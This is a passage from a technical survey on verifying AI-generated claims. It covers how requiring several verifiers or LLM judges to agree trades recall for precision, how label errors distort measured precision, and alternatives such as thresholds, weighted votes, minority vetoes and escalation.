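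A medical example in Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, has the same difficulty. Of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, 12 (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Correcting for a sensitivity of 94.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.1% lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%. But the standard error is 3.7 points, larger than the estimate, mostly because the false-positive rate came from only 32 people without HIV.

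The formula can also give impossible results. The share of claims passed must lie between f and r, so if sampling error puts the estimate of f or r on the wrong side of that share, the corrected share falls below 0% or above 100%. Ravikumar had only three labelled titles that were missing from the film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative.

Dividing by r − f magnifies every error when the two rates are close, which happens when the verifier barely distinguishes supported claims from unsupported ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how large the resulting error can be when a researcher compares two models but measures the judge's error rates on only one. In a test on biology questions, one judge's r − f was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from the other. Using the same rates for both models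 produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) relies on a similar assumption at a larger scale. Its researchers measured GPT-5.4's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and used them to correct results for 65,704 pairs. They note that this correction requires the error rates to be constant throughout.

These rates would not be constant across the tasks in FActBench. The pair passed 88.94% of claims in lay summaries, so its recall there must be at least that high if it does better than chance. On open-ended answers, its recall was at most 50%, going by the human ratings. If a researcher corrected the open-ended score using a recall of 95% and a false-accept rate of 23%, which fit the ordinary summaries, the score would fall from 31.3% to about 12%, even further from the humans' 62.7%.

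## Precision and recall measured claim by claim

Three studies from 2026 have a label for every item, unlike FActBench. One combined a classifier with a language model, another required two commercial verifiers to agree confidently, and the third used committees of up to six models. Requiring the classifier and the language model to agree lost about 1.4 to 12 supported claims for each unsupported claim it stopped, depending on the language model.

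### A classifier and a language model on 2,035 claims

In November 2026, Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues combined the DeBERTa-based NLI classifier described in the first section with each of three small language models: Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used 448 claims from SciFact, a collection of claims paired with research abstracts, and 1,587 from CliniFact, which covers clinical research. The evidence supported 858 of the 2,035 claims (a base rate of 42%), contradicted 152 and was insufficient for 1,025.

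Both verifiers in a pair read the same five sentences, and any disagreement counted as "not enough evidence". A filter that passes only claims labelled "Support" would therefore pass a claim only when both verifiers supported it, which is the unanimity rule. The language models returned only a verdict, and the researchers had switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, so the experiment doesn't test a chain-of-thought judge.

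| | Precision, alone → with classifier | Recall, alone → with classifier | Supported claims lost | Unsupported claims stopped | Loss per error stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.75 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.62 | 172 | 119 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.87 → 0.91 | 0.74 → 0.58 | 137 | 48 | 3 |
| Qwen3 | 0.94 → 0.94 | 0.63 → 0.49 | 120 | 10 | 12 |

The last three columns are calculated from the published rates. Llama alone passed about 635 supported claims (0.74 × 858) and 97 unsupported ones, the latter figure as reported in the study. With the classifier added, it passed about 498 supported claims and, at a precision of 0.91, about 49 unsupported ones. Adding the classifier therefore removed about 137 supported claims and 48 unsupported ones.

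Qwen3's ratio is sensitive to rounding. A precision of 0.94 could be anything from 0.935 to 0.945, so the number of errors stopped could be between about 8 and 13, and the loss between about 9 and 15. The study also reports that requiring agreement corrected only 11 of Qwen3's wrong verdicts. Qwen3 had labelled only two contradicted claims as supported, so the classifier can't have stopped more than 13 wrong passes.

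The classifier rejected between 22% and 24% of the supported claims that each language model had passed. It stopped half of the 236 unsupported claims that Mistral had passed, but only about a quarter of the 37 that Qwen3 had passed. When the first verifier is strong, a weak second one rejects the most supported claims for each error it stops, because it still rejects supported claims at the usual rate but there are few errors left to stop.

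The 37 unsupported claims that Qwen3 wrongly accepted were also harder for the classifier, which accepted roughly 73% of them, compared with about 39% of all unsupported claims. If the two verifiers' errors had been independent, the classifier would have rejected about 23 of the 37 instead of about 10. The sample is small, but the difference is consistent with correlated errors.

Switching to a better verifier would have helped more than adding a second one. Qwen3 alone had higher precision and recall than either Mistral or Llama paired with the classifier. Llama alone also beat Mistral paired with the classifier on both measures. The three language models are similar in size, so an operator using Mistral could have switched to Qwen3 and dropped the classifier at little extra cost.

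### Disagreement and the missing "neutral"

The two verifiers agreed on only 31% to 38% of the claims, depending on the language model. In 75% to 89% of the disagreements, the language model returned "not enough evidence", so a filter using that model alone would also have rejected the claim.

Most of the disagreement arose because the program left "neutral" out of its formula, so the classifier could not recognise missing evidence. Of the 1,025 claims without enough evidence, the classifier labelled 447 as supported and 531 as contradicted. In 61.5% of these 978 mistakes, more than 90% of the weighted probability was neutral, and the verdict depended only on the remainder.

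For one claim, the classifier assigned 97% of the probability to neutral, but the rest favoured entailment enough to give a support score of 0.551. This was above the threshold of 0.52, so the classifier wrongly passed the claim. For another claim, it assigned 96% to neutral and the support score was 0.517, so it rejected the claim even though the evidence supported it. All three language models judged both claims correctly.

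Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried a method that required at least one of the five sentences to have an entailment probability of 0.5 or higher. A claim whose evidence is almost entirely neutral would rarely pass that test. They rejected this method because it scored lower on their tuning set, 0.65 against 0.72. But the tuning set contained no claims without evidence, so ignoring neutral probabilities couldn't lower a method's score.

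Counting neutral as a rejection would therefore probably have made the classifier a better second verifier, though perhaps with a considerable loss of recall. The second example shows that the classifier also labels some supported claims neutral, and a stricter version would reject more of those. On SciFact, where every claim had evidence for or against it, the classifier's accuracy was 74%, close to the language models' 70% to 78%. On CliniFact it was 27%, compared with 79% to 84% for the language models. The high loss with Qwen3 reflects this particular setup and isn't a general result about NLI classifiers.

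### Why macro-F1 is the wrong yardstick

Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues conclude that requiring agreement reduced performance, because macro-F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.60 for Mistral, from 0.72 to 0.67 for Llama and from 0.79 to 0.74 for Qwen3. To calculate macro-F1, one takes F1 for each label,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and averages the results over the three labels, giving each the same weight.

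Macro-F1 is a reasonable way to score a program that must tell supported, contradicted and unproven claims apart. A filter rejects contradicted and unproven claims alike, so confusing the two does no harm, but two thirds of its macro-F1 depends on how well it identifies those two labels. The "contradict" label alone accounts for a third of the score, although it applies to only 7.5% of the claims.

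The same averaging explains why the researchers found almost no change in overall precision. For Llama, precision on "Support" rose by four points, but precision on "not enough evidence" fell from 0.78 to 0.69 because that category now included the supported claims that the vote had rejected. The average stayed at 0.80. A reader who sees only the claims that pass benefits from the higher precision on "Support" without noticing the drop in the other category.

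F1 also weights precision and recall equally, but an operator who chose the unanimity rule cares more about precision. Of the two models that Liu and colleagues found to have opposite weaknesses, Perplexity's Decider had the higher macro-F1 (here averaged over two labels), at 84.6 compared with 78.9 for GPT-6 Sol. But the published error rates imply that 96% of the responses GPT-6 Sol passed were supported, compared with 85% for the Decider. GPT-6 Sol was therefore the better filter for someone who cares about precision, although its recall was 71%, compared with 97% for the Decider.

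Still, the Qwen3 result isn't an improvement by any sensible measure, because its precision on "Support" hardly changed while recall fell by 14 points.

### GauntletScore: two confident readers

The largest relevant test is GauntletScore, which Hobbs and Hinson published in November 2026. Both are founders and shareholders of the company that sells the system. They froze the system, then ran it once on the test portion of LLM-AggreFact and released its verdict on every claim. That portion contains 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, and 22,832 of the claims (78%) are supported. Outsiders can check the score but can't rerun the system, because its rules and the identities of its models are secret.

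Two commercial decision models, Readers A and B, read every claim. If both assign a high probability to the claim being supported, the system passes it. Otherwise it also consults Reader C, a general-purpose language model. Readers A and B settled 5,911 claims without Reader C and were right on 5,837 of them (98.7%).

Those 5,837 claims are only about a quarter of the supported claims in the benchmark. The results by dataset make it possible to work out what Reader A and the whole system did on the same claims:

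| | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | Precision, % | Recall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A alone | 20,495 | 1,686 | 92.4 | 89.8 |
| Whole system | 18,756 | 1,115 | 94.4 | 82.1 |
| Readers A and B both confident | 5,837 | 74 | 98.7 | 25.6 |

A filter that passed only the claims in the last row would pass 14,658 fewer supported claims and 1,612 fewer unsupported ones than Reader A alone, losing about 9 supported claims for each unsupported claim it stopped. GauntletScore instead sends the remaining claims to Reader C and can still pass them.

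The 98.7% figure also reflects two requirements, agreement and high confidence. When any probability of at least 0.5 counts as a pass, Reader A passed 89.8% of the supported claims and Reader B about 88.6%. Even if they had never rejected the same supported claim, both would still have passed about 78% of them. Most of the drop to 26% recall must therefore come from the confidence requirement.

A similar calculation isn't possible for precision because Hobbs and Hinson don't report how often Reader A's high-confidence judgments were right on their own. If that figure was 98%, the second reader added almost nothing, but if it was 95%, requiring agreement stopped most of the remaining errors.

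Precision also depends on the mix of claims. More than half of the benchmark comes from one dataset, RAGTruth, in which 92% of the claims are supported. A filter that passed every RAGTruth claim without checking any would have 92% precision on that dataset. The confident passes may come disproportionately from RAGTruth, but the published results don't break them down by dataset.

### Stricter than one reader, more lenient than another

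GauntletScore counts a contradiction only when two readers agree, so it was more lenient than its strictest reader, Reader C. On a sample of 2,992 claims, Reader C alone kept 79.7% of the supported claims and caught 79.5% of the unsupported ones, while the whole system kept 82.5% and caught 77.5%. If 80% of claims were supported, the system would keep about 22 more supported claims per thousand checked than Reader C, and miss about four more unsupported ones.

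Hobbs and Hinson defend this choice by arguing that false alarms waste an expert's time and lead people to ignore the checker. The argument makes sense when a person reviews the flags. It is weaker when a filter deletes flagged claims automatically, because nobody sees the false alarms, while readers still see the false claims that the filter misses.

Compared with Reader A, on the other hand, the whole system was stricter, at a cost that varied widely between datasets. WiCE, which checks statements from Wikipedia against the pages they cite, and RAGTruth are the clearest examples:

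| | Supported claims in dataset, % | Supported claims lost | Unsupported claims stopped | Loss per error stopped | Change in balanced accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | 31 | 19 | 23 | 0.8 | −3.9 |
| RAGTruth | 92 | 1,178 | 151 | 7.8 | +2.0 |

The extra strictness lowered balanced accuracy, the metric LLM-AggreFact uses for its rankings, on WiCE and raised it on RAGTruth. Yet it lost more supported claims per error stopped on RAGTruth than on WiCE. Balanced accuracy gives the two classes equal weight regardless of size, so RAGTruth's 1,269 unsupported claims count for as much as its 15,102 supported ones. An operator whose text resembles RAGTruth would lose eight supported claims for every error stopped, and could easily miss this in a table of balanced accuracies.

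Hobbs and Hinson had AI agents examine a sample of the WiCE errors, and no person checked the analysis. According to the agents, the system's own mistakes came mostly from rejecting fair paraphrases and from refusing to confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing. Readers A and B had both been right about 9 of the 16 sampled claims that the system wrongly rejected.

The system also contains two small vetoes. One compares the numbers in a claim with those in the source. It rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones, or 3.7 supported claims for each unsupported one. The other blocks a claim when Readers A and B both doubt it as a whole. It rejected 36 supported claims and 17 unsupported ones, a ratio of 2.1. Both vetoes still raised precision, because the claims that the system passed contain about 17 supported ones for each unsupported one, and a veto raises precision when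 the ratio among the claims it rejects is lower than that.

### Committees of one to six judges

Neither of these tests shows what happens as a panel grows. Ullah and Serwadda measured this in February 2026, using database queries instead of factual claims. Six language models each wrote queries for 82 requests, such as finding the customers who had spent more than average. The same six models then served as judges. The researchers applied the unanimity rule to every possible committee, from single judges to all six.

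Their labels don't depend on human opinion. They ran each query on ten databases filled with different data, and counted it as correct only if its results matched those of a query written by a person on all ten. They present the rates for each committee in charts, so the figures here are approximate:

| Judges | Number of committees | Correct queries accepted | Wrong queries accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
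| 1 | 6 | close to 100% for some judges, far fewer for others | over 60% for the most lenient judges |
| 2 or 3 | 35 | just under 100% for the best committees | under about 60% for the best committees |
| 4 or 5 | 21 | lower | low, and similar across committees |
| 6 | 1 | lower, in line with the trend | low, in line with the trend |

Adding judges lowered both the share of correct queries accepted and the share of wrong ones accepted, because each new judge can only veto. Ullah and Serwadda summarise the two rates by subtracting the wrong-query share from the correct-query share. The best single judges scored just under 0.4 on this measure, and the best pairs and trios scored only slightly higher. Larger committees accepted fewer wrong queries mainly because they accepted fewer queries overall.

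A committee's performance depended on its members as well as its size. Committees that contained the two strongest judges, both open models from OpenAI, often ranked near the top. The weakest single judge, CodeGemma 7B, accepted wrong queries at about the same rate as correct ones, or at a higher rate, for almost every query source. Adding such a judge as a second verifier would discard correct queries without improving precision, and might lower it.

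CodeGemma had also been one of the best at writing queries. Ullah and Serwadda had chosen their judges for this skill, partly because teams would trust such reviewers more, but this result suggests that it is a poor guide to how well a model judges. CodeLlama 34B's judgments of its own queries were useless, because it accepted the wrong ones about as often as the correct ones.

The error rates must be based on rather few wrong queries, because five of the six models answered nearly all the requests correctly. If 90% of the 492 queries were correct, for instance, only 49 would be wrong. A committee that accepted 98% of the correct queries and 58% of the wrong ones would then have a precision of 94%, only four percentage points higher than if it accepted every query.

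### How far to trust the labels at 99%

A precision of 98.7% means that 74 of the 5,911 confident passes disagreed with a human label. If the labels were perfect, sampling error would put the true error rate between about 1.0% and 1.6%. But the labels also contain errors, and are probably wrong more often than the confident passes are.

In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked 1,749 claims from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged each claim, and the researchers re-read 344 claims on which a model had disagreed with the label and given reasons that looked sound. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the whole sample) and 159 ambiguous claims (9.1%). These are minimums, since nobody re-read the claims on which all the models agreed with the label.

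The corrections mostly favoured the models. The LLM-AggreFact part of the sample began with 547 supported and 547 unsupported claims. After corrections and the removal of ambiguous cases, 569 supported and 414 unsupported claims remained. If the 74 apparent errors include many claims mislabelled in this way, the real precision of the two confident models is above 98.7%.

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had two language models judge news summaries. Two of the researchers then reviewed cases in which the models disagreed with the human label. In 40 of these cases, both models had passed a summary that humans had labeled unsupported. The reviewers agreed with the models in 27 of the 40, though they could see the models' explanations, which may have swayed them.

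But in 44 cases in the same study, both models had found a hallucination in a summary labeled as supported, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 43. Human annotators evidently miss errors in text that reads well. In *RT4CHART*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the same fault in *RAGTruth*'s labels. Two of the researchers re-read *RAGTruth*'s 2,675 test responses and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original annotators had. A similar review in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) found factual inconsistencies in 128 of 500 summaries labeled "consistent".

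These missed errors matter much more to a high precision figure than the unfair ones do. If all 74 apparent errors were really supported claims, precision would rise by 1.3 points, to 100%. If just 5% of the 5,837 apparent successes were really unsupported, it would fall by almost five points. More generally, if P is the measured precision, a the share of apparent successes that are really unsupported, and b the share of apparent errors that are really supported, then

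true precision = P × (1 − a) + (1 − P) × b.

If b is 27 in 40, as in the news summaries, the true precision would be 99.6% if a is zero, 97.6% if a is 2%, and 94.7% if a is 5%. The value of a for confident passes is unknown. It is probably lower than for supported claims in general, because two verifiers have also approved these claims, but the subtle errors that two verifiers miss may well be the ones annotators also miss.

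In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), annotators read 541 chatbot answers to medical questions and marked the sections that contained errors. GPT-5 read the same sections. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed 834 sections. In nearly all of these, the annotators had disagreed with each other or with GPT-5. In the first reading, an individual annotator had found only about 20% of the errors that the reviewers confirmed.

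GPT-5's measured precision depended heavily on the choice of labels. Only 2% of its flags counted as correct when Cecil and Freedman used just the sections on which all the annotators agreed, but 90% did when they added the reviewers' decisions. A developer with only the first set of labels would have discarded a useful verifier because nearly all its flags looked like false alarms.

The reviewers weren't a perfect standard either. Two medical experts reviewing the same section disagreed 19% of the time, and two fact-checkers disagreed 33% of the time. All of them read the annotators' and GPT-5's comments before settling on a verdict, and in 8% of the experts' judgments, the expert changed "no error" to an error after reading the comments. Some of those changes may reflect a persuasive comment more than a real mistake. The task is also harder than document checking, since the annotators had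 to judge whether claims were medically true without a single source to compare them with.

Labels can also be accurate but measure something other than factual correctness. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a person label 900 answers to general-knowledge questions for factual correctness. They then labelled the same answers automatically by comparing each with a short reference answer. An answer that gives the right name and adds a true date is correct, but the reference doesn't support the date.

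A strict NLI classifier disagreed with the human labels on 474 answers, and in 468 of those cases it flagged an answer that the person considered correct. When prompted to judge whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 answers that people considered correct and accepted only 4 that they considered incorrect. When prompted to judge factual correctness instead, the figures were 76 and 47. Most of the classifier's 468 flags are thus probably right by the definition of "unsupported" used for filters. Testing a document-based filter against labels for truth would make its recall look very poor even if the filter worked as intended.

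Even careful annotators with clear instructions disagree too often to measure an error rate of 1%. Valjakka and colleagues had a second person label 300 of the answers, and the two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, which the researchers call strong agreement. With labels this evenly divided, that kappa means the annotators disagreed on roughly one answer in ten.

Small differences between filters are just as fragile. The classifier stopped only about ten of Qwen3's wrong passes, and a label error rate of 1% would affect about 20 of the 2,035 claims in that test. Changing ten labels could halve or double the loss per error stopped, depending on which labels changed.

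To check whether a filter's precision is really 99%, an operator has to re-read a random sample of the claims that passed, including those on which the verifiers and the original label all agreed. Reviewing only the disputed claims can show where the filter was right and the label wrong, but it misses unsupported claims that the verifiers and the label all accepted. If two people check 300 randomly chosen passed claims against the source, settle their disagreements and find no unsupported claim, the true error rate is probably below 1% (the usual 95% limit). Finding three unsupported claims would be consistent with an error rate between about 0.2% and 3%.

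## Other ways to be strict: thresholds, weighted votes and escalation

An operator can reduce wrong passes without requiring every verifier to agree. They can raise the threshold of a single verifier, block a claim when a few verifiers out of many vote against it, give the more reliable verifiers more weight, or send only the doubtful claims to a stronger model. The main objection to unanimity is that one of these methods may keep more supported claims at the same precision. For a given set of verdicts, unanimity produces a single combination of precision and recall, and the operator has no particular reason to think it is the best available.

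### Raising one verifier's threshold

Raising an NLI classifier's threshold lets fewer claims pass, both supported and unsupported. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-accept rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the chance that a random supported claim scores higher than a random unsupported one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

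A verifier can rank claims well and still have a poorly chosen threshold. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the verifier's area under the curve was 0.881 on 6,921 claims from RAGTruth. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 2,584 claims, 1,549 of which were supported. Precision among the claims it passed was 96.1%, up from a base rate of 82.6%, but recall was only 73%. The same verifier would have produced quite different figures at other thresholds.

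A fair test of two verifiers that must agree therefore compares them with a single verifier made strict enough to match their recall, and then compares precision (or matches precision and compares recall). It isn't enough to show that the pair is more precise than one verifier at its usual threshold.

The earlier example of 1,000 claims, 800 of them supported, shows what such a test can reveal. The single verifier passes 90% of supported claims and 30% of unsupported ones. Suppose that its scores for each class follow a bell curve, and that the two curves have the same width. Raising its threshold until recall falls to 81%, the recall of two independent verifiers, gives the second row:

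| Filter | Supported claims passed | Unsupported claims passed | Precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier, original threshold | 720 | 60 | 92.3 |
| One verifier, higher threshold | 648 | 35 | 94.9 |
| Two verifiers, independent errors | 648 | 18 | 97.3 |
| Two verifiers, correlation of 0.4 on unsupported claims only | 648 | 35 | 94.9 |

The independent pair clearly does better than a single verifier with a higher threshold. To match the pair's precision of 97.3%, the single verifier would need a threshold so high that its recall fell to about 63%. But if the verifiers' errors on unsupported claims have a correlation of 0.4, the pair does no better, and it needs a second model. Real scores rarely follow neat bell curves, so the correlation at which the two methods perform equally will vary.

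Thresholds work only if the verifier is less confident when it is wrong. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of its wrong ones. Raising its threshold to 0.9 could therefore correct at most 31% of its errors. The Decider, Jev and two similar decision models made only 10% to 30% of their errors at that level of confidence, so a higher threshold could correct a larger share of them.

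### Ranking the combinations of votes

Two verifiers that return only labels can produce four combinations of votes, and a filter has to decide which of the four to pass. Suppose one verifier is strong, passing 95% of supported claims and 10% of unsupported ones, and the other is weak, passing 70% and 45%. Their errors are independent, and 800 of 1,000 claims are supported. The claims then divide up like this:

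| Strong verifier | Weak verifier | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Supported per unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 532 | 9 | 59 |
| yes | no | 228 | 11 | 21 |
| no | yes | 28 | 81 | 0.35 |
| no | no | 12 | 99 | 0.12 |

The unanimity rule passes only the claims in the first row. It rejects those in the second row, where 228 are supported and 11 are not, so it loses about 21 supported claims for each unsupported claim it stops. The strong verifier alone has a precision of 97.4% and a recall of 95%. Requiring the weak verifier to agree as well raises precision to 98.3% but cuts recall to 66.5%. This trade makes sense only if passing one unsupported claim does more harm than rejecting about 21 supported ones.

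The general method is to rank the combinations of votes by their likelihood ratio. This is the share of supported claims that receive a combination divided by the share of unsupported claims that receive it. Here the four ratios are 14.8, 5.2, 0.09 and 0.03. The base rate multiplies all of them by the same number, so it doesn't affect the order. A filter should pass the combination with the highest ratio first, then continue down the list until it reaches the maximum number of wrong passes the operator will tolerate.

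In *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007) prove that no other rule based on the same votes has higher recall at the same false-accept rate. The proof applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, and doesn't assume the classifiers are independent.

By their second theorem, if the verifiers' errors are conditionally independent and each verifier does better than chance, a unanimous "yes" always has the highest likelihood ratio. No other rule that uses only the votes can then accept more true claims at the same false-accept rate. Unanimity is therefore efficient in the example, but it is extreme, and most operators would do better to go one row further down the list.

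Even that guarantee fails when errors are correlated. Barreno and colleagues give an invented example in which one classifier passes 70% of positive cases and 20% of negative ones, and a second, barely better than chance, passes 42.5% and 40%. Only 32.5% of the positive cases and 10% of the negative ones pass both. If these were verifiers, claims that only the first passed would be slightly more likely to be supported than claims that both passed, because the first group includes 37.5% of the supported claims and the same 10% of the unsupported ones. Compared with using the first verifier alone, requiring agreement would cut recall by more than half and also lower precision.

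A third theorem covers nested verifiers, where one passes only claims that the other also passes. If each further "yes" makes a claim more likely to be supported, no way of combining their votes beats using one verifier alone or a random mixture of them. GPT-6 Sol and the Decider are nearly nested when they check responses against documents, since the Decider passed almost everything that GPT-6 Sol passed.

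To use the ranking, an operator has to count how often each combination occurs among supported and unsupported claims in a labelled sample. This is easy for two verifiers, but the number of combinations doubles with each verifier added. Five verifiers have 32 combinations and fourteen have 16,384, most of which would never appear in a sample of ordinary size.

When an operator adds a second verifier's veto, the loss per error stopped is the number of supported claims for each unsupported one in the row of this table that the veto discards. The weak classifier that Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues tested produced a poor ratio for the same reason as the weak verifier here. It was usually wrong when it disagreed with a language model: the classifier was right in 12% to 14% of those cases, and the language model in 76% to 78%.

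### Letting a minority veto

With a large panel, an operator can require more than a majority but less than unanimity. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Consensus* with 14 language models as judges. The judges read feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by school students, and decided whether each comment was valid. People had labelled the feedback from six of the models, and about 92.5% of it was valid.

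The judges typically recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. A majority vote did no better, catching 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most of the judges were similarly lenient. Jain and colleagues then rejected a comment whenever at least four of the 14 judges labelled it invalid. This "minority veto" caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and kept 95.5% of the valid ones.

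The following table applies the published rates to 1,000 comments. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the 14 judges.

| Filter | Valid comments passed | Invalid comments passed | Precision, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 925 | 75 | 92.5 |
| Veto by four of the 14 judges | 883 | 52 | 94.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 775 | 35 | 95.7 |

The veto loses about 1.8 valid comments for each invalid one it stops, which is a fairly good rate, but more than two thirds of the invalid comments still get through. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro alone instead stops another 17 invalid comments but loses another 108 valid ones, or about 6.4 for each invalid one. Requiring all 14 judges to accept a comment would be at least as strict as using Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, since that model is one of the 14. It would pass at most 775 valid and 35 invalid comments, and probably far fewer of both.

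The judges failed to return a usable verdict 9.7% of the time, often because their output was in the wrong format. A minority veto ignores a missing vote, but a rule that requires a certain number of approvals counts it as a rejection. If each of 14 judges fails on 9.7% of comments independently, all 14 will return a verdict on only about 24% of them, and a unanimity rule that counts missing votes as rejections would discard the rest regardless of their content. Jain and colleagues repaired the data and reduced the missing share to 3.5%, but under the same assumption, such a rule would still discard about 39% of the comments for missing votes alone.

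Jain and colleagues used the human labels to choose the number four. They chose it for estimating what share of each model's feedback was valid, not for filtering, and it gave the most accurate estimates, with a maximum error of 2.8 points. Four is therefore not a general recommendation. A panel of stricter judges would need a different number, and finding it would again take labels.

### Learning how much each vote should count

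Giving verifiers equal votes works poorly when their quality differs. For each of five types of hallucination, Liu and colleagues combined the three best decision models by majority vote. The vote beat the best single model by about one point of balanced accuracy on two types but scored lower on the other three, including hallucinations checked against a supplied document.

Majority voting can lower precision. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) tested majority votes over repeated calls, each to a judge picked at random from eight. On mathematics problems, going from one call to nine raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra votes mostly confirmed those mistakes. On graduate-level science questions, though,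 the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

A weighted vote gives each verifier a number of points and passes a claim if the points from the "yes" votes reach a threshold. When errors are independent, the ideal weight for a verifier with recall r and false-accept rate f is

ln [ r(1 − f) ÷ (f(1 − r)) ],

the logarithm of how much the odds of support change when its vote switches from "no" to "yes". For the strong verifier in the example, the switch multiplies the odds by 171, and for the weak one by 2.9. Their weights are 5.1 and 1.0, so the weak verifier's objection can never outweigh the strong verifier's approval unless the operator sets a very high threshold. In effect, the unanimity rule always sets the threshold that high.

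When errors are correlated, the operator can estimate the weights from labelled examples, usually with logistic regression, which partly accounts for the correlation. Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, tested this approach with four language models and nine datasets. They scored each answer by measures such as how much repeated answers varied and how confident the model said it was, then trained a program to combine the scores. The best combination ranked answers better than the best single score in 30 of 32 settings, and gains appeared with as few as 100 labelled examples. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another from the same field, the combination still did better in 23 of 28 settings. Logistic regression gave the most stable results.

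The gains were often small. On programming tasks, the area under the ROC curve rose by one or two hundredths, for example from 0.87 to 0.89. The area averages over the whole curve, including thresholds that a strict filter would never use, so a larger area doesn't guarantee higher recall at 99% precision. None of the scores came from comparing an answer with evidence, so the gains only indirectly support weighting the votes of evidence-based verifiers.

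With very few labels, the learned weights can be badly wrong. In *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation*, Zhang, Jones and colleagues (2026) had only about ten labelled examples for each task of checking whether a room plan or poster matched its description. They warn that logistic regression may overfit such a small sample, and that trying to pick the single best verifier may select the wrong one. A method called Weaver, which also learns from how the verifiers vote on unlabelled examples, generally did best, but the researchers first had to remove unsuitable verifiers by checking them against the ten labels.

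Weaver learns from unlabelled votes and tends to give more weight to verifiers whose votes fit a consistent pattern with the others, so verifiers that share a bias can gain weight too. Shin and Sala (2026) argue in *VoirDire* that votes alone cannot show whether judges agree because a text is good or because it is long and fluent. Their method changes such surface features, measures which judges' scores change, and reduces the features' influence on the final verdict. It improved accuracy by up to 5.3 percentage points over existing ways of combining judges. An operator could test verifiers similarly by rewording a claim without changing its meaning, though this would reveal only the biases the operator thought to test.

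### Sending doubtful claims to a stronger model

In escalation, a verifier that needs little compute checks every claim, and the filter accepts its verdict when the verifier's confidence is high enough. The remaining claims go to a stronger model, whose verdict replaces the first. The stronger model can therefore accept a supported claim that the first verifier would have rejected, which a second vote under the unanimity rule cannot do.

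In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked research agents' claims about their sources with an NLI classifier followed by a language model. This checker was right on 95.2% of the claims in FEVER and 87.3% of those in SciFact-Open, a collection of scientific claims. *OmniHallu* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a small trained verifier settles claims when its confidence exceeds 0.85 and a full set of specialised checkers handles the rest.

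Li, Miao and colleagues measured how escalation affects accuracy and cost, using Jev as the first judge and GPT-6 Astra as the second. In one test, the judges checked 3,000 short answers against supplied evidence. Jev's verdict was final if its confidence was at least 0.9, and the remaining 17% of answers went to GPT-6. The combination kept 99.8% of GPT-6's accuracy (88.4%) at 20% of its cost.

The same study shows that a second vote on confident verdicts is often wasted. Across this test and two others, Jev reported complete confidence in 2,332 verdicts and was right on 97.8% of them. Jev and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of these. Requiring GPT-6 to agree would have required 2,332 extra calls and changed almost nothing. Escalation would also have missed the roughly 50 shared errors, though some of those were probably errors in the labels.

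Escalation mainly saves money. Do Rosario and Atef tried it on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact, and according to Hobbs and Hinson, it changed cost more than accuracy. Rao and Callison-Burch compared rubric judges and found that escalating from a decision model to an inexpensive language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. With more expensive language models, the gain was at most 1.7 points. A stronger model improves the result only if it is right where the first one is wrong, and these judges mostly made the same mistakes.

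Liu and colleagues got better results by reversing the usual order. Their most accurate decision model judged every response first, and weaker models checked only the responses on which its confidence was lowest. For checks against a supplied document, this raised balanced accuracy from 82.7% to 84.6%, about two points above GPT-6 Sol, at 1% to 3% of the cost. The weaker models helped here because they could not outvote the stronger one when its confidence was high. Escalation did not improve results on contradictions within a text.

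A poor first judge makes escalation pointless. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a test in which the first judge did little better than chance and the threshold was strict. Between 92.3% and 100% of the items went to the stronger judge, so the operator would have paid for both judges on nearly everything. *RAGScope* (2026) points out that even if a cheap first check chooses sensibly which answers need review, the answers it accepts may still contain many errors, and no second model reads them.

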